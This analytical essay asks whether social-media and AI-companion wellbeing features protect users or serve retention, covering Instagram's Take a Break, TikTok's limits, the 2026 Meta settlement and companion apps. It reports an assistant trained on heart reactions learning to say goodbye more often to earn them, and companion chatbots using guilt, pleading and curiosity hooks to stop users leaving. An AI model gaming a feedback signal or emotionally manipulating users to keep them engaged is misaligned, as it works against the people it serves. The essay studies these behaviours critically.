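Outside researchers need samples just as large, but theirs are much smaller. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers for up to six months, mostly to reduce political hostility. They contacted more than 250,000 people to get 9,386 participants, of whom 3,739 answered the final survey. Recruitment cost over $400,000, or about $107 per final survey response. At that price, the 314,000 responses needed to detect an effect of 0.01 would cost more than $33 million.

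Their results also show why the choice of question matters. The new feeds had no detectable effect on the WHO-5, a standard scale on which people report how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found their daily life interesting. But an index of specific experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. One platform similarly told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but hard to raise teenagers' general wellbeing.

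A late-night limit, for example, should affect the WHO-5's question about waking up rested before it affects the other four. Suppose it improves that answer by 0.05 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. If any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, the total score improves by only 0.013 standard deviations. The auditor would need about 94,000 respondents per group to detect the effect in the total score, but only 6,300 to detect it in the single question. The auditor has to choose the question before seeing the results, because testing all five raises the chance of a false positive.

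Surveying only the users who are affected reduces the number of answers needed even further. If an average effect of 0.01 comes entirely from a tenth of users who each gain 0.10, a survey of that tenth needs only 1,570 answers per group. This works only if the auditor can identify those users beforehand, for instance by their late-night use before the test. Adjusting for the same people's earlier answers also helps, and roughly halves the number needed if earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. Stray and colleagues, who compared people with their own earlier answers, could detect a fall in political hostility of 0.027 standard deviations.

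Collecting more survey responses doesn't correct for bias in who responds. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments include too many very active users and can miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test. If a feature drives unhappy people away, a survey inside the app will miss them and make the feature look better than it is. People who know they are testing a protective feature may also report the benefit they think researchers expect. A firm can avoid this when it tests an unannounced ranking change, but not when it tests a full-screen reminder, because users will notice it.

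### Predicting long-run welfare from short-run results

Some benefits take years to appear, and auditors can't always wait. A surrogate is an early result used to predict a later one, as tumour size is used to predict survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction. The simplest version uses older data to estimate how strongly each surrogate predicts the later outcome, multiplies each estimate by the new experiment's effect on that surrogate, and adds the products.

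Suppose older data link each extra hour of sleep a night with wellbeing 0.20 standard deviations higher a year later, and each extra point of satisfaction with a session with wellbeing 0.05 higher. A break reminder adds three minutes of sleep and lowers satisfaction by 0.04 points, because people dislike the interruption. The predicted effect is

0.20 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.008 standard deviations

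The method requires three assumptions. Assignment to the feature must be random, or as good as random once the analyst adjusts for known differences. The feature must affect the final outcome only through the surrogates. The relationship between the surrogates and the outcome in the older data must also hold for the people in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They estimated the weights from other sites and found that data from the first six quarters at one site predicted the long-run effect on employment there well.

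Surrogates also work well for many product metrics. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often, and because the 63-day outcome was an average that included the first 14 days. Still, the predictions never supported launching a change that turned out to significantly harm the metric.

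A firm that tries to predict welfare in the same way may make the mistake of validating its "welfare" surrogate against retention. Suppose the team behind the break reminder uses the same two early results but estimates their weights from who is still a customer a year later. Sleep might then get a weight of zero and satisfaction a weight of three percentage points. The resulting index would predict that the reminder lowers retention by 0.12 percentage points, and the team would reject the reminder. The index predicts retention, even though every input measures welfare, because the team fitted it to retention.

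In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply as a proxy for user satisfaction with Meta's assistant. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in days 8 to 14. They then trained the assistant to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. In the most aggressive version, hearts rose by 28%, while scores from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16%.

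Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the assistant learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. An auditor who saw only these changes might have mistaken them for a protective feature. Han and colleagues treated the goodbyes as a fault and did not claim to have measured true satisfaction.

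Even a surrogate validated against welfare can rise while welfare falls. People who enjoy their evening videos may be happier on average, but autoplay could increase their enjoyment and still make them worse off by reducing their sleep. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the commercial version, in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

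The best protection is a set of long experiments that measured welfare itself, preferably including some in which welfare and retention moved in opposite directions. The auditor can then check whether the surrogate followed welfare. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a way to score an existing proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails, though it was built for business metrics. Few firms could supply the experiments, because two hundred two-group tests, each able to detect a welfare effect of 0.01, would need about 63 million survey answers.

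### Ranking by predicted survey answers

Many platforms now use surveys to choose content as well as to evaluate it. They ask a small random sample of users about particular items, train a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, and give that prediction a weight in the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop did this.

One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. If a video's predicted rating is two standard deviations above average, we should expect its actual rating to be only 0.4 standard deviations above. The predictions may be more useful than this suggests, because single answers are noisy. If an answer has a correlation of just 0.5 with the person's considered view, the prediction's correlation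 with that view could be 0.4. Small improvements also add up over hundreds of posts.

In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey cut views of misinformation by 12%. But a rise in predicted satisfaction is not evidence that users are more satisfied. The models often use likes and other engagement as inputs, so the prediction may rise because people click more. To measure whether satisfaction rose, the firm would have to survey a new random sample of users after the launch.

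In a recent example, Facebook asks users of Reels, its short-video feed, to rate from one to five how closely a clip fits what they are interested in, as reported in PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's figures, the match between recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) claims that the survey-based model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

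The recommendations may well be better, but the question can't detect overuse, because a chess enthusiast could still give every clip five out of five at two in the morning. The launch also reveals little about Meta's motives, because retention rose too. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that some of their survey models predicted long-term retention and others did not. An auditor can learn more from the models that did not, by checking whether the firm still gives those survey answers any weight in its ranking.

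### Measures to read together

For a late-night break reminder, an auditor could compare the two randomised groups on six measures. The table shows the pattern each hypothesis predicts.

| Measure | Helps users but costs revenue | Helps users and revenue | Helps only revenue | Does almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use across all apps | Falls | Falls | Steady or rises | Steady |
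| Waking up rested | Improves | Improves | Steady or worsens | Steady |
| Next-day regret, including people who left | Falls | Falls | Steady or rises | Steady |
| Share of customers who try to leave | Steady or rises | Usually falls | Falls if the feature builds a habit | Steady |
| Share of those who succeed | Steady | Steady | Falls if the feature adds obstacles | Steady |
| Lifetime value | Falls | Rises | Rises | Steady |

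Real results may fit none of the columns. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people spent more time on X and less on Facebook and Reddit, felt less political hostility and reported slightly worse experiences. Whether they were better off depends on how much weight one gives to each of these outcomes. A test that is too small can also produce results that look like the last column, so the auditor should decide in advance what size of effect would matter and check that the test can detect it.

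An auditor can't determine the firm's purpose from results that match the second column, but can learn more by comparing doses. Suppose the firm tested reminders after forty minutes and after twenty, and both beat having no reminder on every measure. If moving from forty minutes to twenty produces the pattern in the first column, the choice between them is a divergence case, and the auditor can use the dose the firm launched to bound its welfare weight.

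## What does the record of platform wellbeing features show?

Outsiders rarely learn which versions of a protective feature a firm considered and rejected, but they learned about one in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook children and of hiding the risks. Their lawyers questioned Instagram's head and a former employee about a reminder called Take a Break. Meta denied the accusations and settled in the trial's second week without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whose account was right.

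### Instagram's Take a Break

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021. It let people set a reminder that appeared after they had scrolled for a certain time and suggested a ten-minute pause. The reminder was off by default, and people could ignore it.

Meta announced the reminders in a blog post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, a day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people. According to *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but he left out how few teenagers set them.

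George Volichenko, the former Meta data scientist who testified in Oakland, joined Instagram's mental wellbeing team in April 2022. One of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the reminder feature, and he found that almost none did. Instagram considered turning it on by default but decided that this would hurt its core metrics too much. According to Stanciuc, he testified that there was a lot of fear inside the company that an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines. He also told the jury that his manager had confirmed his suspicion that the safety tools came second to growth. He left in early 2023, about eight months before more than 40 states sued Meta, according to the legal news service MLex (2026).

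Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in late 2024, and Mosseri testified that they had Take a Break on by default. The default seems to be a slightly different tool, however. Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) describes a dismissible notice that appears after 60 minutes of use in a day. This notice reaches a teenager who opens the app thirty times for two minutes each, whereas Take a Break responded only to long sessions.

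### What the percentages count

Reports of the trial give at least five figures for how many teenagers used Take a Break.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Mosseri's blog post, December 2021 | Teenagers in early tests who kept the reminder on, out of those who had set it |
| 1.8% | An internal Meta document | Teenagers who used the feature "at one point", out of all teenagers |
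| 0.18% | Volichenko's testimony about the first half of 2022 | Teenagers who turned the feature on, out of all teenage users |
| Under 0.165% | Measurement by Volichenko's team | Teenagers who turned it on and then took the break, out of all teenage users |
| About 0.2% | A later review | Take-up among teenage users |

Only the first figure excludes teenagers who never set the reminder, so it could be accurate even if very few did. Mosseri agreed under questioning that parents could not have known how few teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed that number (NPR, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026).

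The tenfold gap between 1.8% and 0.18% is harder to explain. The higher figure may include everyone who had ever tried the feature, or come from a different period. The choice of figure hardly affects the result. If every user of the feature cut their use by ten minutes a day, average daily use across all teenagers would fall by about 11 seconds at the higher figure and about one second at the lower.

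If the two lowest figures cover the same teenagers and the same months, up to nine in ten of those who turned the reminder on took a break. In that case, nearly all the drop-off came earlier, because teenagers had to find the setting and choose to turn it on. Turning the reminder on by default would remove that requirement, although teenagers who never asked for a reminder are more likely to ignore it.

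### Meta's defence

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the trial's first witness, called Take a Break "a feature that's designed to fail". The low usage figures alone don't support that claim, because most platforms find that only a few per cent of people use optional controls. A team that sincerely wanted the feature to work could have seen similarly low use.

Mosseri gave roughly this account. He said the reminders had helped, but much less than Instagram had hoped, and that he wished the company had fixed the problem sooner. He said that use had "significantly improved" since then, and that the early figures no longer mattered because of the default. A lawyer for Colorado replied that the default came only after the states had sued.

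Meta's broader defence was that it had recognised the problem and kept trying to address it. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt says in The New Indian Express' *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial* (2026) that there can be no dispute that Meta tried to come up with tools for people who struggle with their use. Mosseri said there were "no silver bullets" and that many measures have to add up. They may, but even fifty features that each reached 0.2% of teenagers, with no overlap between them, would together reach only 10%.

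The number of features is also a poor guide to the amount of protection. In September 2025, Béjar and four advocacy groups published an evaluation of 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers. They found 60% were unavailable or did not work as advertised, according to ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026). Meta called the findings "misleading" and "dangerously speculative". The evaluators were critics of the company, but anyone with a test account could check much of their work.

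Meta's side could also argue that a small share of a huge platform is still a lot of people. Instagram has two billion daily users. If a tenth of them are teenagers, 0.2% of those 200 million teenagers is 400,000, and a tool that helps that many is worth having. This is a good reason to have built the feature, but a better one to have turned it on by default. If only 5% of the teenagers had paused when a default reminder appeared, that would have been ten million people.

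### What the rejected default reveals

The launch of Take a Break is almost no evidence of Meta's purpose, because Meta gave up next to nothing by offering an opt-in version. Its rejection of the default version is much more informative. That decision is close to a divergence case, since Instagram's staff expected the default version to reduce use, and it would have reached far more teenagers.

Teenagers probably lost little when Meta rejected the default reminder, since they could have dismissed it. But Meta's purpose depends on what it expected the reminder to do. The reminder could cause large declines in use only if many teenagers stopped scrolling when they saw it. If staff had expected teenagers to swipe it away, Meta could have gained good publicity with little loss of use. It is therefore hard to defend the decision on the grounds that the reminder would not have worked. Meta could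 still argue that teenagers would have valued the extra time on the platform.

The timing also counts against Meta. Instagram rejected a default prompt to stop in the period Volichenko described, the states sued in October 2023, and a default arrived in late 2024. Meta's legal risk rose in between, but the benefit to a teenager of being told to stop had not obviously changed. If a firm that cared about its users had a 20% chance of behaving this way and a purely commercial firm had a 60% chance, an auditor who started at even odds would end up 25% confident that the firm cared.

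I would not put the figure much lower, because the evidence has gaps. Volichenko spent less than a year on the team, and his account of why leaders said no may be second-hand. "Core metrics" probably means use, which differs from lifetime value. Staff also feared a decline, but that doesn't show they had forecast one. An auditor would want to know whether Instagram ever ran an A/B test of the default version and, if so, how much use fell.

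Even thorough internal records may not show what decision-makers knew. The states' lawyer asked Mosseri about messages between employees preparing a presentation for him on harmful content. The employees mentioned advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data he would see, to reduce his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known about this exchange.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

Since March 2023, TikTok has set a default limit of 60 minutes a day on every account belonging to someone under 18. When the hour is up, the app asks for a passcode, which users aged 13 or over can enter themselves to keep watching.

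Kentucky's 2024 lawsuit against TikTok quotes internal documents about the app's daily time limit tool for teenagers. In TikTok's tests, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, which was still 47 minutes over the limit. According to the lawsuit, TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. TikTok responded that the complaint cherry-picked quotations and took old documents out of context.

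A firm trying to protect teenagers or one trying to retain them could have launched the limit, since TikTok lost very little by it and it probably helped few teenagers. The choice of success measure is better evidence of TikTok's aim. A team that wanted to protect teenagers' sleep would presumably have measured late-night use, and would have tried a stronger version after seeing use fall by only a minute and a half. The project manager's remark is more ambiguous, because a team might sincerely want to give people control over their time without caring whether the total falls.

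TikTok has since made that argument publicly. In *New ways we're helping our community build balanced digital habits* (Loftus, 2025), the company's American head of trust and safety says that a good relationship with a device depends on feeling in control as well as on screen time. The post introduces Well-being Missions, short tasks that earn people badges. The first missions teach people about TikTok's screen-time tools. TikTok reports that "nearly 40%" of people who saw the entry point chose to explore the missions.

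This figure has the same weakness as Instagram's 90%. TikTok did not promote the missions inside the app during the test, so few users may have come across them. If 1% did, 0.4% of all users explored them. Those who explored a mission also did not necessarily go to bed earlier. Badges give people another reason to open the app, as do the breathing exercises and calming audio that TikTok was testing. The exercises and audio might help someone who is anxious at midnight, but a firm interested only in retention would also have reason to offer them.

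### Trials of limits and friction

Researchers outside the platforms have tested stronger tools, mostly on people who wanted to use their apps less. The app one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, then asks whether they still want to open it. In the six-week study that Skeggs and Orben describe, people closed the restricted app after 36% of these pauses.

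A longer study, *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024), followed 1,039 one sec users for an average of 13.4 weeks. Users tried to open the restricted apps less often over time, so they had not just learned to tap through the pause. When they took periodic breaks from one sec, their use rose again, but it fell quickly once they turned the tool back on. The study had no comparison group without one sec, and its participants had chosen to install it, so it is weak evidence of how the pause would affect a teenager who had not chosen it.

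*Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It?* (Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues, 2022) compared two sets of tools in Chirp, an alternative app for reading Twitter that the researchers built and 31 people used for four weeks. At some times Chirp offered changes inside the feed, such as filters for tweets and a notice when there was nothing new to read. At other times it offered a dashboard of time spent and nudges to close the app. The changes inside the feed increased people's sense of control over their use. The dashboard and nudges did not, and participants tended to think those tools were for other people.

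Thirty-one people is a small sample, and feeling in control is only part of welfare. Still, the result raises a doubt about dashboards and reminders, the wellbeing features most platforms have built.

| Tool | Who had it | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break, opt-in | Any teenager who turned it on | Suggested a ten-minute pause | About 0.2% take-up |
| TikTok's limit | Everyone under 18, by default | Asked for a passcode after an hour | 1.5 minutes a day less use |
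| Limits in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues | Volunteers whom surveys guided through the set-up | Enforced a limit people set themselves | 22 minutes a day less use |
| one sec | People who installed it | Added a short wait before opening an app | Fewer attempts to open it over time |
| Chirp's feed | 31 Twitter users | Filtered tweets and showed when new ones ran out | Greater sense of control |
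| Chirp's dashboard | The same 31 people | Showed time spent and suggested stopping | No significant change |

A strong tool that few people choose can have about the same average effect as a weak one that everybody gets. If 5% of teenagers used the limits from the 2020 experiment and each cut 22 minutes a day, the average across all teenagers would fall by 1.1 minutes, a little less than with TikTok's default. But the limits would give large reductions to a few teenagers who wanted them, and could easily do more good than the default.

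These trials can't show a platform's purpose, because no platform made the decisions in them. But they help an auditor estimate how much welfare a platform gave up by choosing a dashboard instead of changing the feed.

In 2018 Instagram made a change much like the one that worked in Chirp. It began telling people "You're All Caught Up" when they had seen every recent post from accounts they followed. In 2020 it started putting suggested posts from other accounts below that notice, so the feed continued past it. A firm's decision to weaken a protection after launch is better evidence of its motives than the launch itself, though some people who reached the notice did want more to look at. An auditor should ask what Instagram's tests showed about the people who had been using the notice to stop.

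### Hidden like counts

Hiding likes was meant to reduce social comparison, but the Project Daisy tests described earlier found at most a small benefit. When Instagram made hidden likes optional in May 2021, Mosseri told reporters that hiding them had less effect than the company had expected on how people felt and how much they used the app. He said some people liked the change and others disliked it.

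If that is right, the case tells us little about how much weight Meta gives to user welfare, whichever way the company decided. The internal reports that Daisy reduced revenue and engagement would matter more if an auditor could see how large the reductions were. Making Daisy optional is also easier to defend than making the break reminder optional, because users disagreed about Daisy.

### The 2026 settlement

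The settlement decides several of these choices for Meta. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), and Meta has six months from that date to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18, some of which become stricter if other platforms agree to similar ones.

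| Term | If Meta acts alone | If rivals match it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit, which only a parent can lift | Two hours | One hour |
| Night block, which only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Notifications, blocked by default | 10pm to 7am, and 8am to 3pm on school days | The same |
| Like counts | Hidden | Hidden |

Meta must also offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. The ban on misleading statements could cover another claim like "more than 90%". Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, add that the terms include pauses during use, and an independent auditor will check compliance. Direct messages are exempt, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so teenagers can still message friends at night.

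These limits are much stronger than Take a Break because teenagers can't dismiss them. How much they cost Meta depends on how many teenagers go over them. Instagram's 2022 milestones projected average use of 46 minutes a day in 2026, so two hours is well above typical use. If five teenagers used the app for 10, 25, 45, 80 and 160 minutes a day, a two-hour limit would affect only the last of them and remove 12.5% of the group's total use. A one-hour limit would affect two and remove 37.5%.

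The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta will pay about $11.7 billion in ten annual instalments, and up to $5 billion more if rival platforms sign comparable agreements. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award to Texas, and the conditional part at about $5.3 billion. To trigger the conditional payment, YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and pay the same amount between them.

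Meta wants this even though, if its rivals agree, it will pay more and lose more of its teenage users' time. It says that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". The evidence partly supports this. When Goodman and colleagues paid people to use Instagram less, only 29% of the time they gave up went to activities away from their phones. If the same held for the teenager who uses Instagram for 160 minutes, a one-hour limit on Instagram alone would free 100 minutes, of which 71 would go to other apps. If those apps had limits too, teenagers would probably spend more of the time sleeping or with friends.

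A commercial firm would want the same condition for a different reason. A teenager who moves to TikTok for the second hour may form a habit there and bring friends, so Meta could lose the first hour too. According to Politis' *Meta Settlement Ties Bigger Payout to Rivals' Cooperation*, the New York Times describes the condition as a way to stop competitors from gaining an advantage. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) argue in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could benefit Meta by pushing rivals to accept the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

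If Meta really hopes its rivals will agree, then limits on them must be worth more to it than the extra $5 billion plus whatever it would lose by going from two hours to one. That would imply that Meta worries more about losing teenagers to competitors than about teenagers spending less time on its apps. But the promise may be cheaper than it looks. Spread over ten years, $5 billion is about $500 million a year, or 0.25% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. If Meta thinks there is only a one in ten chance that both rivals will agree, the expected cost is a tenth of that. Legislators may find it hard to force limits on the rivals, since a court has already blocked a Virginia law that would have set a one-hour daily limit.

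So the terms are poor evidence of how much Meta values its users. Any firm might have accepted them to end the case, as Meta did. By Meta's own filing, penalties could have reached $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that figure unlikely or impossible.

The newsletter Platformer reports that the two-hour limit and the overnight block on notifications last ten years if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions, but only five if they don't. Teenagers moving to other apps could justify a looser limit when Meta acts alone, but not an earlier end, because a two-hour limit on Instagram that does some good in the fifth year should do about as much in the sixth. A wish to avoid ten years at a disadvantage explains the difference better than concern for teenagers does.

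If the rivals hold out, Meta will be free to drop the limit in about 2031. By then it will have five years of data on how the limit affects teenagers' sleep and its own revenue. If the limit helped teenagers and cost Meta money, and Meta kept it with no agreement requiring it, that would be better evidence of concern for users than anything in the record so far, unless Meta simply expected another lawsuit.

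## How do the tests apply to companion apps?

When Meta's two-hour limit closes a teenager's Instagram feed, she can still message her friends. Companion apps have no equivalent feature to close off, because the attachment that may keep users up too late is also what they pay for. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app for an hour every evening, feels less lonely and renews his subscription each month. His renewals would be the same whether the app comforts him or has replaced people who would have comforted him better.

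Several of the usual measurements fail for companion apps. A user who benefits from a companion would rate every chat highly, feel no regret and want a lot of money to give it up, but so might someone who had become dependent on it. Weakening users' attachment can also hurt them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play.

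### Do companions reduce loneliness?

De Freitas and colleagues cite some evidence from their own earlier work that companions reduce loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. In one part of that work, 314 people chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week.

*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) summarises other findings, which are mixed. In one study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, 25.4% of posts reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. But research on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with user-made characters, links regular use to lower wellbeing, especially among people who use it in place of human support. Selection bias may affect both results. People whom a companion has harmed may not stay on a forum for its fans, and people may turn to Character.AI because they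 are already unhappy.

The week-long study tested only fifteen minutes of use a day. Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter, says in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it and the top 1% spent three to four hours. The relief found in the study is weak evidence of what four hours a day does, and a week is too short to show whether people stop ringing their friends.

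A firm could test this by having its companion suggest calling a friend whenever the user mentions one. If those users became less lonely but chatted and paid less, the firm would face a divergence case. An auditor could learn more about the firm's purpose from whether it kept the feature than from any loneliness score.

### Emotional farewells

Unlike users of a feed, many chatbot users say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and the rate passed 50% in very long ones. A companion app therefore often receives a message that shows exactly when someone wants to stop.

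The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges they sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them coded the app's reply. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 messages "real farewells", although the users were simulated. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used them.

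Flourish shows that a companion app can politely let users go, but it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, so its maker had less to gain from longer chats. The replies from the other five don't prove that anyone planned them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from developers' instructions or emerged in training, and whether designers know how common they are. On platforms where users write the characters, a clingy goodbye may come from a character someone wrote to be clingy.

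The paper then reports three preregistered experiments, although its abstract refers to four, with about 3,500 American adults in total. In the first, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and it replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last, other people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

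| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in real apps | Average stay after the reply | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | Has "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | Complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
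| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The ordinary goodbye in the last experiment was a cooler "Okay. That's all for now".)

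Every tactic kept people talking. After the curiosity hook, they sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.2 after a friendly goodbye. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The hook worked partly through curiosity, and anger led people to send more messages under all five tactics, sometimes to tell the companion off. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving. Another experiment found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't need a long relationship.

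These effects are small in absolute terms. Even the hook added only 82 seconds, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so few were giving up sleep to stay. The effects would matter more if a companion did this every night, but nobody has yet measured that.

The ratings in the last column give a firm that cares only about LTV a reason to drop the ugliest tactics. Suppose an app that sells messages earns $10 a month from each customer and loses 10% of its customers monthly, so each customer is worth $100. Pleading raises the monthly margin to $10.30 but also raises the loss rate to 11%, so LTV falls to about $94. A curiosity hook raises the margin to $10.80 without changing the loss rate, so LTV rises to $108. The firm would stop its companions from pleading, perhaps announce this as a safety measure, and keep the hook.

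An auditor should therefore give little credit to an app that stops begging users to stay, and should check whether the firm has also removed the hook. A firm that removes the hook gives up $8 per customer and can't expect much praise for it, because most users never objected to it.

However, the ratings came from people who had read one exchange with a stranger's companion. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year may take pleading as affection. If so, pleading could be profitable with the most attached users, and the auditor would need to see the firm's test results for heavy users separately.

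### What a dark-pattern audit can show

A dark pattern steers users into choices against their own interest. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) looked for dark patterns across the whole interface of five leading companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each app, from signing up to buying and cancelling a subscription, and recorded the screen. For everything after sign-up, two researchers independently checked each recording against a list of questions, then met to reconcile their notes and record any remaining disagreements.

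The annotators counted 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved missing, late or misleading information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved the layout of choices, often a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The other 89 fitted none of the prepared questions. After discussion, the annotators still disagreed about 23 of the 276, often over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

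The total shows that these apps often steer people, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. The tiny X counts as much as a false claim about what a subscription includes, and annotators can find more in an app with more screens. The walkthroughs were also short and involved no ordinary users, so they can't show who gave in to the steering or later regretted it.

Rauh and colleagues also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, where the app presented a character as human. These are even harder to interpret, because a character's claim to understand how someone feels counts as an instance but may also help a lonely person feel heard. A law or audit that eliminated every instance might remove some of the benefit along with the risk.

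The audit can't establish intent either, and its definition of a dark pattern applies "regardless of designer intent". But the same team's policy brief, AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), treats the use of known manipulative designs as "a sufficient indicator of the designer's intent". This goes too far, because a language model wrote the text in at least 84 of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, possibly without anyone planning it, and a small team may copy its subscription page from a rival. The inference is more reasonable when someone had to build a feature for the purpose. Linky, for example, puts its daily rewards on the subscription screen, so people who collect them are likely to see the prices every day.

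Developers' own accounts are better evidence. Noé Campo, who runs a small companion site called Seewa AI, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he had built a system to email people who stop replying for several days. One sample message, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?", is clearly meant to bring the user back. Campo had fewer than 400 users when he spoke to the Bureau, so his methods may not be typical of Replika or Character.AI.

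### Protective and retentive versions

The same four features appear in many companion apps, and each could serve either purpose.

| Feature | Protective version | Retentive version |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Appears early enough to matter, and the character then lets the user go | Appears after hours of chat, and the character coaxes the user back |
| Age check | Comes before the first chat and is hard to fake | Asks for a tick in a box |
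| Crisis referral | Pauses the role-play and helps the person reach support | Shows a hotline number while the character presents itself as the better listener |
| Memory | Helps with what the user asks for, and the user can read, delete or export it | Provides material for messages that bring people back, and the user loses it on leaving |

California and New York now regulate all four to some extent. Once the law requires a feature, having it is no longer evidence of a firm's purpose, as happened with Meta's private accounts, but the dose can still be informative if the law sets only a minimum. Suppose a law requires a reminder every three hours, and 30% of caring firms but only 6% of commercial ones would choose 45 minutes instead. An auditor who started at even odds would be 83% confident that a firm with the 45-minute reminder cared about its users, and 43% confident for a firm that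 stayed at three hours.

### Break reminders

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion apps to remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours during a continuing chat. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) sets the same interval for users of all ages, but the notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human.

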